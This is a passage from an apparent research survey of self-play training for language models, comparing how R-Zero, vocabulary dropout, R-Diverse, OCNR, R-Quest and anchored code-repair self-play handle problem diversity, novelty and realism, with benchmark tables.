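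- **New numbers.** One problem asks for the smallest n such that n, n + 1 and n + 2 are divisible by 3, 5 and 7. Another uses 5, 7 and 11. The answers are 54 and 20, but the method is the same.
- **New stories.** In one town, ten houses in a row need painting in three colors, with no two neighbors alike. In another, a mayor picks from ten colors for 20 houses. With n houses and k colors, both come down to k × (k − 1)^(n − 1).

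The mayor's problem is also invalid as written. It requires a unique color for each of 20 houses, but there are only ten colors.

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so it misses much of the repetition in the underlying tasks. Li, Huang and colleagues sorted 200 of R-Zero's fifth-round training problems by task and found that three types made up 59.5% of them. BLEU, the word-overlap measure that the penalty uses to group problems, had split the largest type into 22 groups. The penalty equals a group's share of the batch, so if a type fills 22% of the batch, each of its problems should lose 0.22 in reward. If the type is split into 22 equal groups, each problem loses only 0.01. The proposer can therefore keep repeating a high-reward type of problem as long as it changes the wording.

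### Removing words at random

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, keep the proposer from relying on fixed templates by blocking a random 15% or 25% of the tokens in its vocabulary, except those it needs for formatting. They change the blocked tokens with each batch so the proposer can't adapt to any one set.

They measured variety in several ways. Self-BLEU measures how much wording the problems share. The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different problem types from the problems' embeddings. The novelty rate is the share of problems whose embeddings are far from those of all problems in earlier rounds. Epiplexity estimates how much learnable structure the problems contain.

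In ordinary R-Zero, most of the narrowing happened between the first and second rounds. Self-BLEU and the novelty rate barely changed, so they didn't reveal it. The reward may not reveal it either. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) found that rewards can rise steadily over nine rounds while epiplexity remains unstable.

Blocking 25% of the vocabulary halved Self-BLEU, raised epiplexity by about 35% and added about 15 effective problem types. The effect on the solver depended on its size:

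| Average on six benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.1% | 38.9% |
| R-Zero loop | 38.3% | 39.4% |
| 15% of vocabulary blocked | 39.3% | 41.1% |
| 25% of vocabulary blocked | 36.5% | 43.8% |

The stronger setting raised the larger model's score by 4.4 points and lowered the smaller model's. Three small competition exams accounted for over 80% of that gain, and the baseline's score on one of them varied widely between runs.

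Variety may not be the only cause, because the solver in the dropout run also had more problems to learn from. In the last round, the 8B proposer produced 1,408 problems of suitable difficulty with dropout and 510 without it. Dineen and colleagues then trained a fresh 4B model on only the problems whose answers GPT-5-mini had confirmed. It reached 41.3% with problems from the dropout run and 38.2% with problems from the ordinary run. This rules out wrong labels as the explanation, but the dropout set was probably still larger.

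Dropout doesn't make the proposer more accurate. In every version, its own answers were right only 32% to 39% of the time by the last round.

### Remembering earlier problems

R-Zero's penalty also covers only the current batch, so the proposer can return to an old idea in the next round. R-Diverse adds a memory of earlier problems to the penalty and compares problems by method instead of wording. A separate model turns each problem into a short Python solution with generic variable names, and an encoder measures how similar two solutions are. By this measure, the chicken-and-rabbit puzzle about heads and legs is nearly the same as a puzzle about cars and wheels.

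Suppose a new problem's greatest similarity to any earlier one is x and its average similarity to all of them is z. The memory penalty is

½ × (x − 0.5) + ½ × (z − 0.25)

where a negative bracket counts as zero. A problem with x at 0.9 and z at 0.35 loses 0.25, half of the highest possible reward for difficulty, which is 0.5 in this version. R-Diverse also uses the similarity of solutions for the penalty within each batch, and it mixes old problems into the solver's training so that the solver doesn't forget them.

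GPT-4o judged how many new problems duplicated earlier ones. With R-Zero the share rose from 71% to 84% over the rounds, and with R-Diverse it fell from 59% to 53%. These figures are high partly because GPT-4o's instructions were to count problems that used the same technique as duplicates and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. On Qwen3-4B, R-Diverse reached 52.6 after five rounds, while R-Zero peaked at 49.1 and then fell to 42.9. R-Diverse scored 49.6 without the memory penalty and 50.5 without the comparison of solutions, so both seem to have helped.

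*OCNR* (2026) measures a problem's novelty using the solver's internal representations. A small detector learns the representations of problems the solver has already trained on, and the proposer receives a higher reward for problems that the detector scores as unfamiliar. The paper reports that this prevents the later decline and improves results on mathematics and programming.

Li, Huang and colleagues compared these methods with R-Quest under the same conditions, taking the best of five rounds for each:

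| Average on seven mathematics benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | OctoThinker-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.2 | 24.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 28.3 |
| OCNR | 49.6 | 28.1 |
| R-Diverse | 49.8 | 28.6 |
| R-Quest | 51.6 | 30.7 |

R-Diverse led R-Zero on Qwen3-4B by 3.5 points in its own paper but by only 0.7 in R-Quest's comparison, where OCNR did slightly worse than R-Zero on the other model. The comparison may understate both methods, because R-Quest's developers rebuilt them from their published descriptions. R-Quest also benefited from GPT-5.6 Sol's labels. Even so, the gains from variety alone look modest over five rounds.

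Too much pressure for variety can also hurt the solver. R-Quest compares each new problem with eight others from the same batch and withholds the difficulty reward if any is of the same type. If a type makes up a share p of the batch, a problem of that type passes with a probability of about (1 − p)^8, which is 43% when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%. With 16 comparisons instead of eight, the problems became more varied but the solver did worse. The researchers suspect that the stricter check also removed harder versions of familiar problems, which are useful for learning.

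### Bugs that nobody would write

A task can be valid, new and suitably difficult but still prepare a model poorly for real work. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to put bugs into working programs and to repair them. Unit tests, which check what a program does, confirm that each bug breaks something and that each repair works. The proposer gets the highest reward when the solver's four attempts succeed at an intermediate rate.

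As the loop ran, the bugs became harder for a fixed solver, and the solver became better at fixing bugs from a fixed proposer. The strict filter kept the tasks valid, but the bugs became less realistic because the tests didn't check whether a person or a coding assistant would ever make such a mistake. On bugs from real sources, the solver improved at first and then got worse, especially on those that people had written or edited.

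Choi and colleagues corrected the drift with 900 reference bugs, drawn equally from programs that people wrote, model-written programs that people edited, and the mistakes of two language models. The solver trains on some of these bugs directly. The proposer gets a bonus when its edits resemble the reference bugs more closely than its recent edits did on average.

On 127 programming tasks the model hadn't trained on, this raised the average repair rate by 7 points over ordinary self-play, from about 29% to 36%. The gain was 11 points on bugs from language models and 3.4 on bugs people had written or edited. The test bugs came from the same four kinds of source as the reference bugs, so it is unclear how well the benefit extends to other kinds. A little human data seems to help similarly elsewhere. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* reports that it delays R-Zero's plateau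 and reduces drift.

### One set of weights or two

R-Zero gives the proposer and solver separate weights, while Language Self-Play, *Survive or Collapse* and the code-repair experiment use one model for both. The evidence about which is better is mixed. Dineen and colleagues found that training their 8B proposers did not make them better at solving mathematics problems. The proposers scored 38.9% before training, 38.8% after ordinary R-Zero training and 38.4% after training with dropout. If writing problems doesn't teach a model to solve them, sharing weights does little except save memory.

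Kuba and colleagues' shared model did improve, however, and the gradients of the attacker and defender in the previous section hardly conflicted. CoVerRL's results suggested that practice in a second role can directly improve a model's answers. None of these experiments compared shared and separate weights in the same proposer–solver loop, so they can't settle the question.

Separate weights also allow pairing a larger proposer with a smaller solver. When Dineen and colleagues paired an 8B proposer with a 4B solver, the solver averaged 38.8%, only slightly more than the 38.3% it reached with a 4B proposer. Vocabulary dropout lowered the mixed pair's score by 1.4 points. They suspect that the larger proposer was already poorly calibrated to what was difficult for the smaller solver, and that pressure for variety made this worse.
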